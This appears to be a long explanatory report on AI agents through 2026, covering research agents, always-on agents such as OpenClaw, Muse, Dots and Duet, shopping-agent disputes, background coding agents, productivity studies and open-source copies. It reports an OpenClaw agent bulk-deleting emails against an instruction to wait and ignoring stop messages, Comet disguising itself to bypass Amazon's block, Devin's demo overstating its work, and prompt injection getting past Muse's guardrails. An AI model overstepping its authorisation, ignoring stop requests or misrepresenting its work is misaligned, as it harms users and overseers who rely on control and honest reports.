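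Exam scores of this kind are a weak measure of a report's quality, because the exam requires short answers and a report needs accurate citations and sensible judgment about sources. OpenAI built a more relevant test, BrowseComp, from 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Deep research answered 51.5% of them in April 2025. People who tried the questions gave up on about 71% after two hours. The comparison favours the agent, though, because OpenAI wrote the test and had trained deep research on similar tasks.

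*DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues, 2025), an outside comparison, tested the agents on 100 research tasks written by specialists and used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Google's agent produced about 111 supported citations per report, OpenAI's 41, Perplexity's 31 and xAI's 8. The share of citations that supported their claims was 90% for Perplexity, 84% for xAI, 81% for Google and 78% for OpenAI, whose agent was the most expensive at launch. Products with nearly identical feature lists therefore differed a good deal in what they delivered.

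A wrong citation is also harder to notice in a polished twenty-page report than in a chat reply. OpenAI admitted at launch that its agent could invent facts, mistake rumours for authoritative sources and sound more certain than it should. The user can catch these mistakes only by opening the links, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

### OpenClaw

The first widely discussed always-on agent came from one programmer, Peter Steinberger, who added its first code on 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026 the project, by then named OpenClaw, had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark software they like. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, reported those figures and the news, also from 15 February, that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

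OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and many enthusiasts bought a small Mac to run it. The user writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The software passes each message to a language model, which can run commands, edit files and control a browser. "Always-on" mostly refers to OpenClaw's scheduler, which can start the model working without a new message from the user. For example, the user can write an instruction once and have the scheduler send it to the model at seven every morning.

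Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, ran into an obvious risk of this design in February 2026. She told OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until she approved. It began deleting emails in bulk and kept going after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it by hand.

She explained that the real inbox was far larger than the one she had practised on. When a session's text grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary had left out her instruction to wait, which existed only in the conversation. If the harness itself had blocked deletions until she pressed a button, summarising the conversation could not have removed the block.

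The large companies moved quickly to offer what people liked about OpenClaw. Willison identified two selling points, phone control and scheduled tasks. Anthropic released versions of both in the last week of February, although its scheduled tasks at first ran only while the user's computer was awake. In May Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent for Gmail, Calendar and its other apps, which Willison described as a competitor to OpenClaw. In late July he said Spark had "yet to prove itself".

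OpenClaw was still mainly a tool for programmers in September, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). The article called Muse one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company.

### Muse, Dots and Duet

Muse, Dots and Duet came out within about six weeks in September and October 2026. Each runs in the cloud on a virtual machine with its own browser, so it can work while the user's laptop is off. They differ more in what they do without being asked and in who could get them.

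| | Muse | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does unprompted | Makes suggestions and continues work on goals the user has set | Reads permitted sources and saves private notes | Sends a morning briefing and checks connected apps every few hours |
| Access at launch | United States, with a free version | Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and Business Premium customers wherever ChatGPT operates | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waiting list |
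| Known limits at launch | Prompt injection sometimes got past its guardrails in tests | Users cannot see or edit its memories | Misreads conversations, misjudges urgency and is weak at personal errands |

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports, based on OpenAI's help pages, that users can generally loosen or tighten what a dot does on its own, but cannot lift the read-only limit on its unprompted research. Scheduled work follows different rules because the user requested it in advance.

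In OpenAI's example, a dot notices that the user's internet bill has gone up by $15 a month and looks for a better deal. It can do this without being asked because it only has to read. To switch providers, it would have to fill in forms and commit the user to a contract, and approval rules apply to those steps. Meta also promotes Muse as a way to lower a bill, and says the agent can negotiate for its owner once the owner has shared the goal. Owners can also adjust how proactive Muse is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

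Duet checks more often but offers less help with this sort of errand. Anthropic aimed it at professionals and small-business owners, and admitted that it is not as good at personal jobs such as buying tickets, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*. At launch, users could not watch its browser, and its background checks used up their plan limits faster than ordinary chats. An always-on agent uses computing power even on days when its user wants nothing, and somebody has to pay for that. Meta covers the cost for its free users and sells larger allowances at $20 and $100 a month.

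Anthropic and Meta both built their checks outside the model, so the checks cannot be forgotten as Yue's instruction was when she lost her emails, though they can still make wrong decisions. In Duet, the card that asks for approval is a separate part of the software, so text in a web page cannot trigger the approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Another check looks for private information in outgoing messages and browser uploads, but Anthropic concedes that it may miss some or block harmless messages. Muse has a separate agent, Sentinel, that does a similar job, but attacks still occasionally got through in pre-launch tests, Mathrubhumi reported.

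These agents also build up a record of their users, and users' control over it varies. Disconnecting an email account from a dot or from Duet stops new access but does not erase what the agent has already stored. Muse's users can tell it to forget particular things. At launch, Dots users could not view or correct individual memories. They could only reset the dot, which also erased its conversations and scheduled tasks.

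Muse had the strongest commercial start. It drew millions of downloads within weeks and moved the share prices of companies that investors thought it might help or hurt, according to *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in autonomous AI push*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Instinct, a startup that also makes a personal agent, quadrupled its valuation to $10 billion in a little over a month. Downloads show curiosity more than satisfaction, and there is much less evidence on how many people kept using these agents or how often the agents completed errands correctly.

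OpenAI's launch went less smoothly, with the agents repeatedly failing to give spoken updates in the live demonstration. One employee blamed this on releasing every update at once. The day before, OpenAI had decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably keep to what users had authorised. Dots ran instead on the existing GPT-6 Astra, which chief executive Sam Altman described as the company's best model at following directions. A financial analyst quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* thought the product was so clearly aimed at professionals that Meta would be relieved.

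That relief may have been brief. By early December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* had announced that Dots were available to $20 subscribers worldwide, including in the European countries it had left out in September. For American users, Dots could now check out at online shops, with the user approving each purchase. OpenAI also said that a dot had become less likely to ask for permission it already had. In ten weeks, a product for people on expensive plans had become a fairly direct competitor to Muse.

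### Websites that block agents

An agent with a capable model and its user's full permission can still fail because the website's owner does not want it there. This had already happened to ByteDance's phone agent in China. In the United States, the leading dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon put up a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update within a day to get past it. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep seeing its ads.

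Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether a shopping agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's. Perplexity compares its agent to a friend whom a shopper sends to the store with a list. Amazon replies that a store may still refuse the agent entry, particularly if it hides its identity. Both companies have money at stake. Amazon earns a great deal from advertisements that an agent would skip, and it has its own shopping agents, but it also has to deal with refunds and stolen accounts when someone else's agent goes wrong. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon for the time being and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, because Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

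Other companies have acted without going to court. In February 2026, eBay changed its terms to forbid agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has approved them. An online retailer blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security risks. The Indian Express does not name the retailer when it reports the block, but its account suggests it was Amazon. Agents that run in the cloud are probably easier to block than Comet was, because their requests come from data centres instead of the customer's home.

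A developer cannot stop websites from blocking its agent by launching sooner or training a better model. If an agent is asked to find the cheapest vacuum cleaner at four shops and one shop blocks it, the agent can carry out every step correctly and still recommend the wrong vacuum cleaner. Launching sooner may even make the problem worse if a website's operators first notice the agent as a surge of unexplained traffic.

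Developers can negotiate for access to websites. Operator launched with the cooperation of companies such as Instacart and Uber, and Muse and Duet can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. In August 2026 OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare began supporting WebMCP, which lets agents use a website through structured commands instead of clicking its buttons. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that Amazon is talking to other companies about shopping agents, so its objection seems to be partly about terms. If access comes to depend on such agreements, it will favour companies like Meta and OpenAI, which can offer a shop many millions of customers, over the developer of a future project like OpenClaw, who would have little to bargain with.

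## Coding agents that work in the background

Coding agents rarely meet the obstacle that stopped Perplexity's shopping agent at Amazon, because the code's owners choose to use them. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX sold coding agents, most of which could work in the background. A background agent takes a task, works on a remote machine while the programmer does something else, and returns a finished change for review.

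### Why code became the main contest

Code suits agents partly because tests give automatic feedback, as in the earlier example of the shop discount. Version control also makes mistakes easier to undo. Most programmers keep their code in Git, which records each batch of changes as a "commit", and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes every commit as a reversible change. A programmer who can undo an agent's whole afternoon of work with one command has less reason to approve each edit. But undoing a commit restores only the code, not customer records that a faulty program has already deleted.

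AI developers also use the coding agents they build. Claude Code began as an internal tool at Anthropic, where an engineer who saw the agent get stuck could fix it the same day. A company that builds an agent for lawyers first has to find lawyers willing to test it. Coding agents also bring in a lot of revenue from token use and may speed up AI research, so AI developers had more to gain from leading in coding than in flight booking.

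### One background job

Suppose a small company sells invoicing software and keeps the code, with its full history, in a repository on GitHub.

1. A customer in Poland complains that exported invoices show "?" where they should show "Ł". A developer writes this up as an issue, GitHub's name for a task or bug report, and assigns it to the agent as she would to a colleague.
2. The agent's provider starts a virtual machine in a data centre and copies the repository onto it. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version alone.
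3. The model finds the export function and writes a plan: reproduce the fault, change the character encoding, add a test. Google's agent, Jules, shows its plan to the developer before it edits anything.
4. The agent edits two files and writes a test that exports an invoice for a customer named Łukasz.
5. An old test now fails because the import function still expects the old encoding, so the agent changes that function too.
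6. Once everything passes, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. GitHub notifies the developer.
7. A colleague reads the changes and remembers that one large customer feeds its invoices into an accounting program from 2009, which cannot read the new encoding. She asks for a setting that keeps the old format. The agent adds it, and she merges the pull request.

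The agent might work unsupervised for twenty minutes, but reviewing the result required knowing a fact about one customer that appeared in no test or file.

Running an agent remotely also reduces the need for permission requests. An agent on a programmer's laptop may be able to reach personal files and passwords, so early local products often asked for approval before running a command. (Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review later passed many of those decisions to software.) An agent on a disposable machine that holds only a copy of the code can usually continue without asking, and the developer reviews the result.

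### From Devin to the Codex app

Cognition's Devin introduced this way of working to a wide audience in March 2024. Cognition reported that Devin had resolved 79 of 570 sampled issues (13.86%) from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The best earlier result without human help was 1.96%, but it came from a model that had to write its fix in one attempt. Devin could run code, read the errors and try again for up to 45 minutes, so much of the improvement may have come from the harness.

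A promotional video also showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job description and the code. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up a computer-vision program on Amazon's cloud, but Devin did not deliver them. Some of the bugs it fixed were in files it had created itself. Brown did the work in about 36 minutes, while timestamps in the video suggested that Devin took hours.

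Cognition opened Devin to general customers in December 2024 at $500 a month. Three researchers at the small AI laboratory Answer.AI then gave it 20 tasks over a month. Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14, and produced inconclusive results on 3. The researchers could not predict which tasks would work, and Devin sometimes spent days on impossible approaches. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but the trial shows how far the product was from replacing a software engineer.

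Devin's format outlasted its early reputation. Volunteers started an open-source copy, now called OpenHands, within days of Devin's announcement, and larger companies built similar products over the following year. Claude Code, which Anthropic previewed in February 2025, instead ran in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and worked on the user's own files alongside any editor. Less than two months later, OpenAI released a very similar tool, Codex CLI, and published its source code. Google released Gemini CLI in June with a large free allowance.

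Four companies brought out background agents at almost the same time in mid-May 2025. Cursor previewed its version, OpenAI released a cloud service also called Codex, GitHub introduced its Copilot coding agent on 19 May, and Google opened Jules to the public a day later. All four companies must have already been working on their agents, since such a product takes more than a week to build. Microsoft and Google also held their annual developer conferences that week, which explains part of the timing.

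Competition had a clearer effect on price and access. Cognition had cut Devin's entry price to $20 in April. Jules was free for five tasks a day, while OpenAI offered cloud Codex only to business customers and individuals who paid $200 a month. On 3 June OpenAI extended Codex to $20-a-month subscribers and let users give the agent internet access during a task, which it had blocked at launch.

Anthropic had the best-known terminal agent but no cloud version of its own until October 2025. Later that month, Cursor redesigned its editor so that a programmer could run up to eight agents at once, each on a separate copy of the code. Google's Antigravity, a free editor released in November, had a dedicated screen for starting and supervising agents. Its agents could also open a web application in a browser, test it and return screenshots as evidence.

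In February 2026 OpenAI released a similar control panel, the Codex desktop app for the Mac. In April it let Codex operate other programs on the computer with its own cursor, a month after Anthropic had let Claude control users' Macs. An agent could then build an app, click through it and detect that a button did nothing. By then the coding agent could also do much of the office work for which Anthropic was selling Cowork.

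### Convergence

Each company soon had to match its rivals' features, and the same ones appeared in one product after another. The months below are those commonly cited for the first public version, including previews.

| Feature | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel jobs in the cloud | October 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Subagents | July 2025 | March 2026 | January 2026 |
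| Memory that the agent writes itself | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2025 |
| Scheduled jobs | March 2026 | February 2026 | March 2026 |

A subagent is another agent that the main agent starts to do part of a task. It might read forty files to find where a program handles passwords and return only the answer, so the text of those files doesn't fill the main agent's limited working space. Memory lets an agent keep information from one session to the next, such as the command that runs a project's tests. Scheduling lets an agent run at set times, such as every morning to check for new bug reports.

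None of the three products was first with every feature. The last to add subagents did so eight months after the first. The gap was ten months for memory but only one for scheduling. Demirer and colleagues also note that the distinction between interactive and background agents has become less clear, since Codex and Claude Code can each work either way.

Coding agents with similar features differ widely in use. On an average weekday in the summer of 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) counted about 71,000 public pull requests from Claude Code, 23,000 from Codex, 7,400 from Cursor's agents, 6,000 from Jules, 3,000 from the Copilot agent and 1,250 from Devin. *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that such counts are possible because coding agents tend to leave explicit traces, such as a co-author credit on a commit. The counts miss private company code, where much of the paid work happens,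 and work from which users have removed the credit. Even so, Devin, the first of these products, would rank near the top only if its use were greatly undercounted.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Cursor and Windsurf, another AI code editor, grew by reselling models from laboratories that then began selling coding agents themselves. In an example with invented numbers, a user pays Cursor $20 a month. Cursor pays Anthropic $15 of that for Claude, and the computing costs Anthropic $8. Cursor keeps $5 for its other costs and profit. If the same user instead pays Anthropic $20 for Claude Code, Anthropic can spend $15 on computing, which provides nearly twice as much use, and still have $5 left.

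Cutting off a reseller is still risky for the lab. In this example, Anthropic earns $7 from each Cursor user and $12 from each user who buys the original amount of use directly. If it stops supplying Cursor, it earns more only if over 58% (7/12) of those Cursor users move to Claude Code. The rest may choose another model in Cursor.

In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power for its long-term partners. Windsurf's customers could still connect to Claude with their own accounts, but that was less convenient and often more expensive.

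OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues in a $2.4 billion deal that also licensed Windsurf's technology, and Cognition bought the rest of the company, which then regained access to Claude. Four months later Google released Antigravity, which offered Claude alongside Google's own Gemini models. Anthropic was again supplying a direct competitor, although Google was also an investor in Anthropic.

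Cursor tried to reduce its dependence on other companies' models by training its own, beginning with Composer in October 2025. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, then agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Jules. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI unit.

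On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI did not trust the new owner. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also allowed cancellation only for a limited time after a change of owner, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

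IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the decision as a competitive move that helps Codex. Both explanations may be right, because a company that fears a rival will train on its models' output has a commercial reason to enforce its terms, and OpenAI also had a product that competed with Cursor.

Instead of cutting off Cursor's access, OpenAI extended it on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX replaced the Cursor name with Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in Grok Build. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had refused to supply in August. OpenAI says the agreement also includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses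 Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*).

Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI has not described the protections in detail. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed either motive, but a popular editor can clearly be worth keeping as a customer even when a rival owns it.

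### More code, fewer extra releases

Agents can produce pull requests all night, but users benefit only when someone finishes and releases the software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 to see how much of the extra code was released. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same week would have been less reliable, because many non-adopters were probably using AI on private projects.

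The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For background agents it counts only work that the agent itself submitted.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

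The study's headline results add up these columns, giving about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The release figure includes no contribution from background agents, because they cannot publish releases themselves and the study could not isolate their share of the releases that people published. The study therefore shows that background agents produce many pull requests, but not whether they led to more finished software.

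Even among interactive agents, the rise in releases varied. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by only 0.2% for Codex and 1.3% for GitHub's interactive agent, all with wide margins of error. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted more capable programmers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the increase in activity could also come from timing, since people often pick up a new tool when they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro had no lasting increase in commits, while those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting increase of 23%. Timing is therefore unlikely to explain a 109% rise, but it could explain much of a 20% rise in releases if it affects releases similarly.

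The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the material it receives, and σ measures how easily that material can replace human effort. The study's results are consistent with σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by about 26%, and so would unlimited code, because people would still have to review and assemble it. If σ were 1, ten times the code would more than triple the output.

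This calculation holds human effort fixed, but programmers can move time from writing to reviewing. The researchers also chose σ to fit the pattern they had found, so the fit does not prove that human work is the bottleneck. Part of the extra code may be worth less. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a smaller rise on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or people have yet to find them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

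*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed in the same months.

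Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. After allowing for other reasons that output was rising across the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. They are more confident that AI increased output than in the size of the increase, because the tools weren't randomly assigned and some of their other methods gave smaller effects. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI and more as they kept using it, so a short trial would miss most of the benefit.

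The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers weren't meeting such a target by splitting one change into two. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in newer code, but in code from before 2022 it was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

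He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. It used Cursor and Claude Code and added in-house agents only near the end of the study period, so the study does not measure background work separately. A merged pull request is closer to finished software than a line of code, but the researchers did not measure whether the merged changes were useful to customers. Both studies end before the stronger models of late 2026, which may write code that needs less checking.

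### Review becomes the bottleneck

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company handled this mostly by giving the work to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
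| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share that people approved without comment stayed around half. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully, but a reviewer with twice as many changes to check has less time for each. AI pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. These measures of code quality can miss faults that take months to appear and code that slowly becomes harder to understand. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research that found open-source projects worked faster in the short term after adopting Cursor but also took on more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder.

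Code review has also declined elsewhere, though AI use is only part of the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a small number of prolific contributors must account for it. Among a group the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% before agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

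In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. AI-assisted changes from developers with little stake in a project were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from its core members, although a newcomer's code would normally deserve closer review.

Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor now all sell agents that review pull requests, so they can charge once for writing code and again for checking it. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of code that people no longer read. In the invoice example, an AI reviewer could have caught the outdated import function if the tests had missed it, but it would have had no information about the accounting program from 2009 unless someone had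 written that down.

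## Open-source copies of proprietary agents

Claude Code came to cost $856 per developer per month at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a free alternative is appealing. Since 2024, outside programmers have responded to several well-known agent launches, sometimes within a day, by releasing open-source versions that anyone may read, run and change. These programmers have usually copied only the harness, however, and still rely on a model that someone else spent months training.

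### Why a copy can take a day

A working agent needs little harness code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and runs the basic agent loop with a single tool, the command line. Its makers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, in the same range as those of harnesses about a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't prove that the extra code is useless.

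Building a model takes far more work. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model that anyone can download, took about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need 168 days to do that. Copiers can skip training because the laboratories sell access to their models, even to people building a rival product.

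Developers of open-source copies take much of the design from demonstrations of the original. OpenAI disclosed little about the software underneath deep research, but anyone who watched it could see it search, open pages, change its plan and write a report. *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models and code, set itself 24 hours to build the same thing. The company started from its own agent library and took a text browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, a Microsoft research project, so the 24 hours don't include the time spent building those parts.

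### Three kinds of copy

A harness-only copy reproduces the software around the model and uses a model through paid access, sometimes from the company whose product it imitates. An open-model copy runs on a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces), so no supplier can cut off access to the model. A trained copy includes a model that the copy's developers trained for the same kind of task the original performs.

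The scores in this table come from the products' own makers, except in the row for OpenCode, a free coding agent. That row compares the models alone, using figures from a public leaderboard.

| Original | Copy | Kind | Delay | Copy's score | Original's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | OpenDevin, now OpenHands | Harness only | Days | 26.0% on SWE-bench Lite | None on that set |
| Devin | SWE-agent | Harness only | About 3 weeks | 12.47% on SWE-bench | 13.86% on a sample of it |
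| OpenAI's deep research | Open Deep Research | Harness only | 2 days | 55.15% on GAIA | 67.36% |
| OpenAI's deep research | Tongyi DeepResearch | Trained | 7 months | 43.4% on BrowseComp | 51.5% |
| Manus | OpenManus | Harness only | About a day | None at launch | No shared test |
| Claude Code | OpenCode with GLM-5.2 | Open model | 16 months | 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek's Super-agent | Harness prototype | 20 months | None reported | No shared test |

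### Copies with a score to compare

SWE-agent came closest to Devin, although "copy" is probably the wrong word. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), of the Princeton group behind SWE-bench, built it as part of their own research on how to design software for models to use. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 286 of the benchmark's 2,294 issues. The two agents' scores differed by 1.4 percentage points, but Cognition had tested Devin on only 570 issues, and with a sample of that size chance could move the score by about 2.8 points either way. The agents also worked under different limits, 45 minutes per issue for Devin and $4 for SWE-agent.

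The harness made a large difference to GPT-4 Turbo's performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, the model solved 2.7% when it received relevant files and had one attempt to write a fix, 11% with an ordinary command line, and 18% with SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.7 points over the command line, but the command-line agent in that comparison had not seen a worked example. When both agents had an example, the gain was 7 points.

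Some of it came from simple rules, such as showing the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time and rejecting edits with syntax errors. Other ideas lowered performance. When a search tool showed its results one at a time, the agent tended to look through every match and solved fewer issues than with no special search tool (12.0% against 15.7%).

OpenDevin, a volunteer project, copied Devin's idea more directly. It had more than 188 contributors by the time *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described it under its new name. Its agent solved 26% of SWE-bench Lite, but this does not show that it had overtaken Devin, because Lite is a different set of problems. SWE-agent also scored much higher on Lite than on the full benchmark. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the same OpenHands agent solved only about 7%, so a better model nearly quadrupled its score with no change to the harness.

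Hugging Face tested its copy of deep research on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps. For one question, the agent must work out which fruits in a 2008 painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later appeared in the film *The Last Voyage*. The best earlier open framework, Magentic-One, had scored about 46%. Hugging Face credits most of its gain to letting the model write its actions as short programs. The model can then run twenty searches with a single loop, instead of the twenty separate requests needed in the usual format. The same setup scored 33% with the usual format.

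Accounts differ on which model the copy used. Tangermann's *Researchers Replicate OpenAI’s Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours* cites project leader Aymeric Roucher, who told Ars Technica that the copy "worked well" with OpenAI's o1. The Decoder reported that it relied on open models. Roucher's account is more convincing, since Hugging Face listed a switch to open models such as DeepSeek-R1 among its future plans, and users of the public demonstration received error messages from OpenAI's service. Tangermann took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's tools had become easy to replace. But if the copy ran on o1, its users were still paying OpenAI, or Hugging Face was paying for them.

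Hugging Face's Open Deep Research scored 12 points below OpenAI's agent. OpenAI used a version of o3 trained for web research with reinforcement learning, and Hugging Face did not try to reproduce that training. Open Deep Research's browser also read only text. Roucher, posting on Hacker News as m-ric, said that Open Deep Research was "not a production app" and that web browsing was the main thing to improve.

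OpenAI's product was not the first of its type either. Google already had a version, and an open-source project called gpt-researcher had been doing agentic web searches since 2023, according to *Agents Go Deep*.

Alibaba trained its own open model for research tasks, Tongyi DeepResearch, and released it in September 2025. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* reports that it reached the top of Hugging Face's list of most-downloaded models. In Alibaba's own tests, it beat the launch version of OpenAI's agent on Humanity's Last Exam, 32.9% to 26.6%, but lost on BrowseComp. It can fairly be called a replication, though it took seven months and OpenAI's product had changed by then.

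### Copies of the interface

Manus, an agent from a Chinese-founded startup, attracted worldwide attention in March 2025, when only people with an invitation code could use it. The United Nations University describes it as dividing a task among several specialised agents, much as a manager would. *OpenManus*, by Liang, Xiang and colleagues, offered a free version that needed no invitation code. The team said they launched the prototype within three hours and called it "a simple implementation". They came from MetaGPT, an open-source project that had been building systems of cooperating agents since 2023.

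Users of OpenManus had to connect it to a model themselves. This was less of a handicap because Manus also ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and a copier could rent similar ones. But the version built in three hours had no score on a shared test, so it showed only that the visible routine of planning, browsing and writing files was easy to reproduce. Thompson's *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days* reports that it gathered more than 16,000 stars in two days, but people often star projects they have never run. The team soon started a companion project, OpenManus-RL, to train models by reinforcement learning, which suggests that it did not expect the harness to be enough.

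DeepSeek published Super-agent on 31 October 2026. The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) that the agent follows developers' group chats and proposes fixes without being asked. DeepSeek says it wants the agent to be as useful as it can while taking up very little of people's attention.

DeepSeek presented Super-agent as a challenger to Claude Code, which was then 20 months old. Super-agent's most distinctive feature is closer to Claude Tag, which Anthropic had introduced four months earlier to monitor Slack channels. DeepSeek called the release a proof of concept, and some experts doubted that it improved much on existing systems, according to The News International's *DeepSeek releases proactive coding agent prototype*.

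Copying at this level can be slow, even for a company that trains its own models. DeepSeek wanted to release an agent-focused model by the end of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Preps AI Agent For End-2025 To Rival OpenAI* (2025). It did not set up a harness team until 2026.

### The copies that lasted

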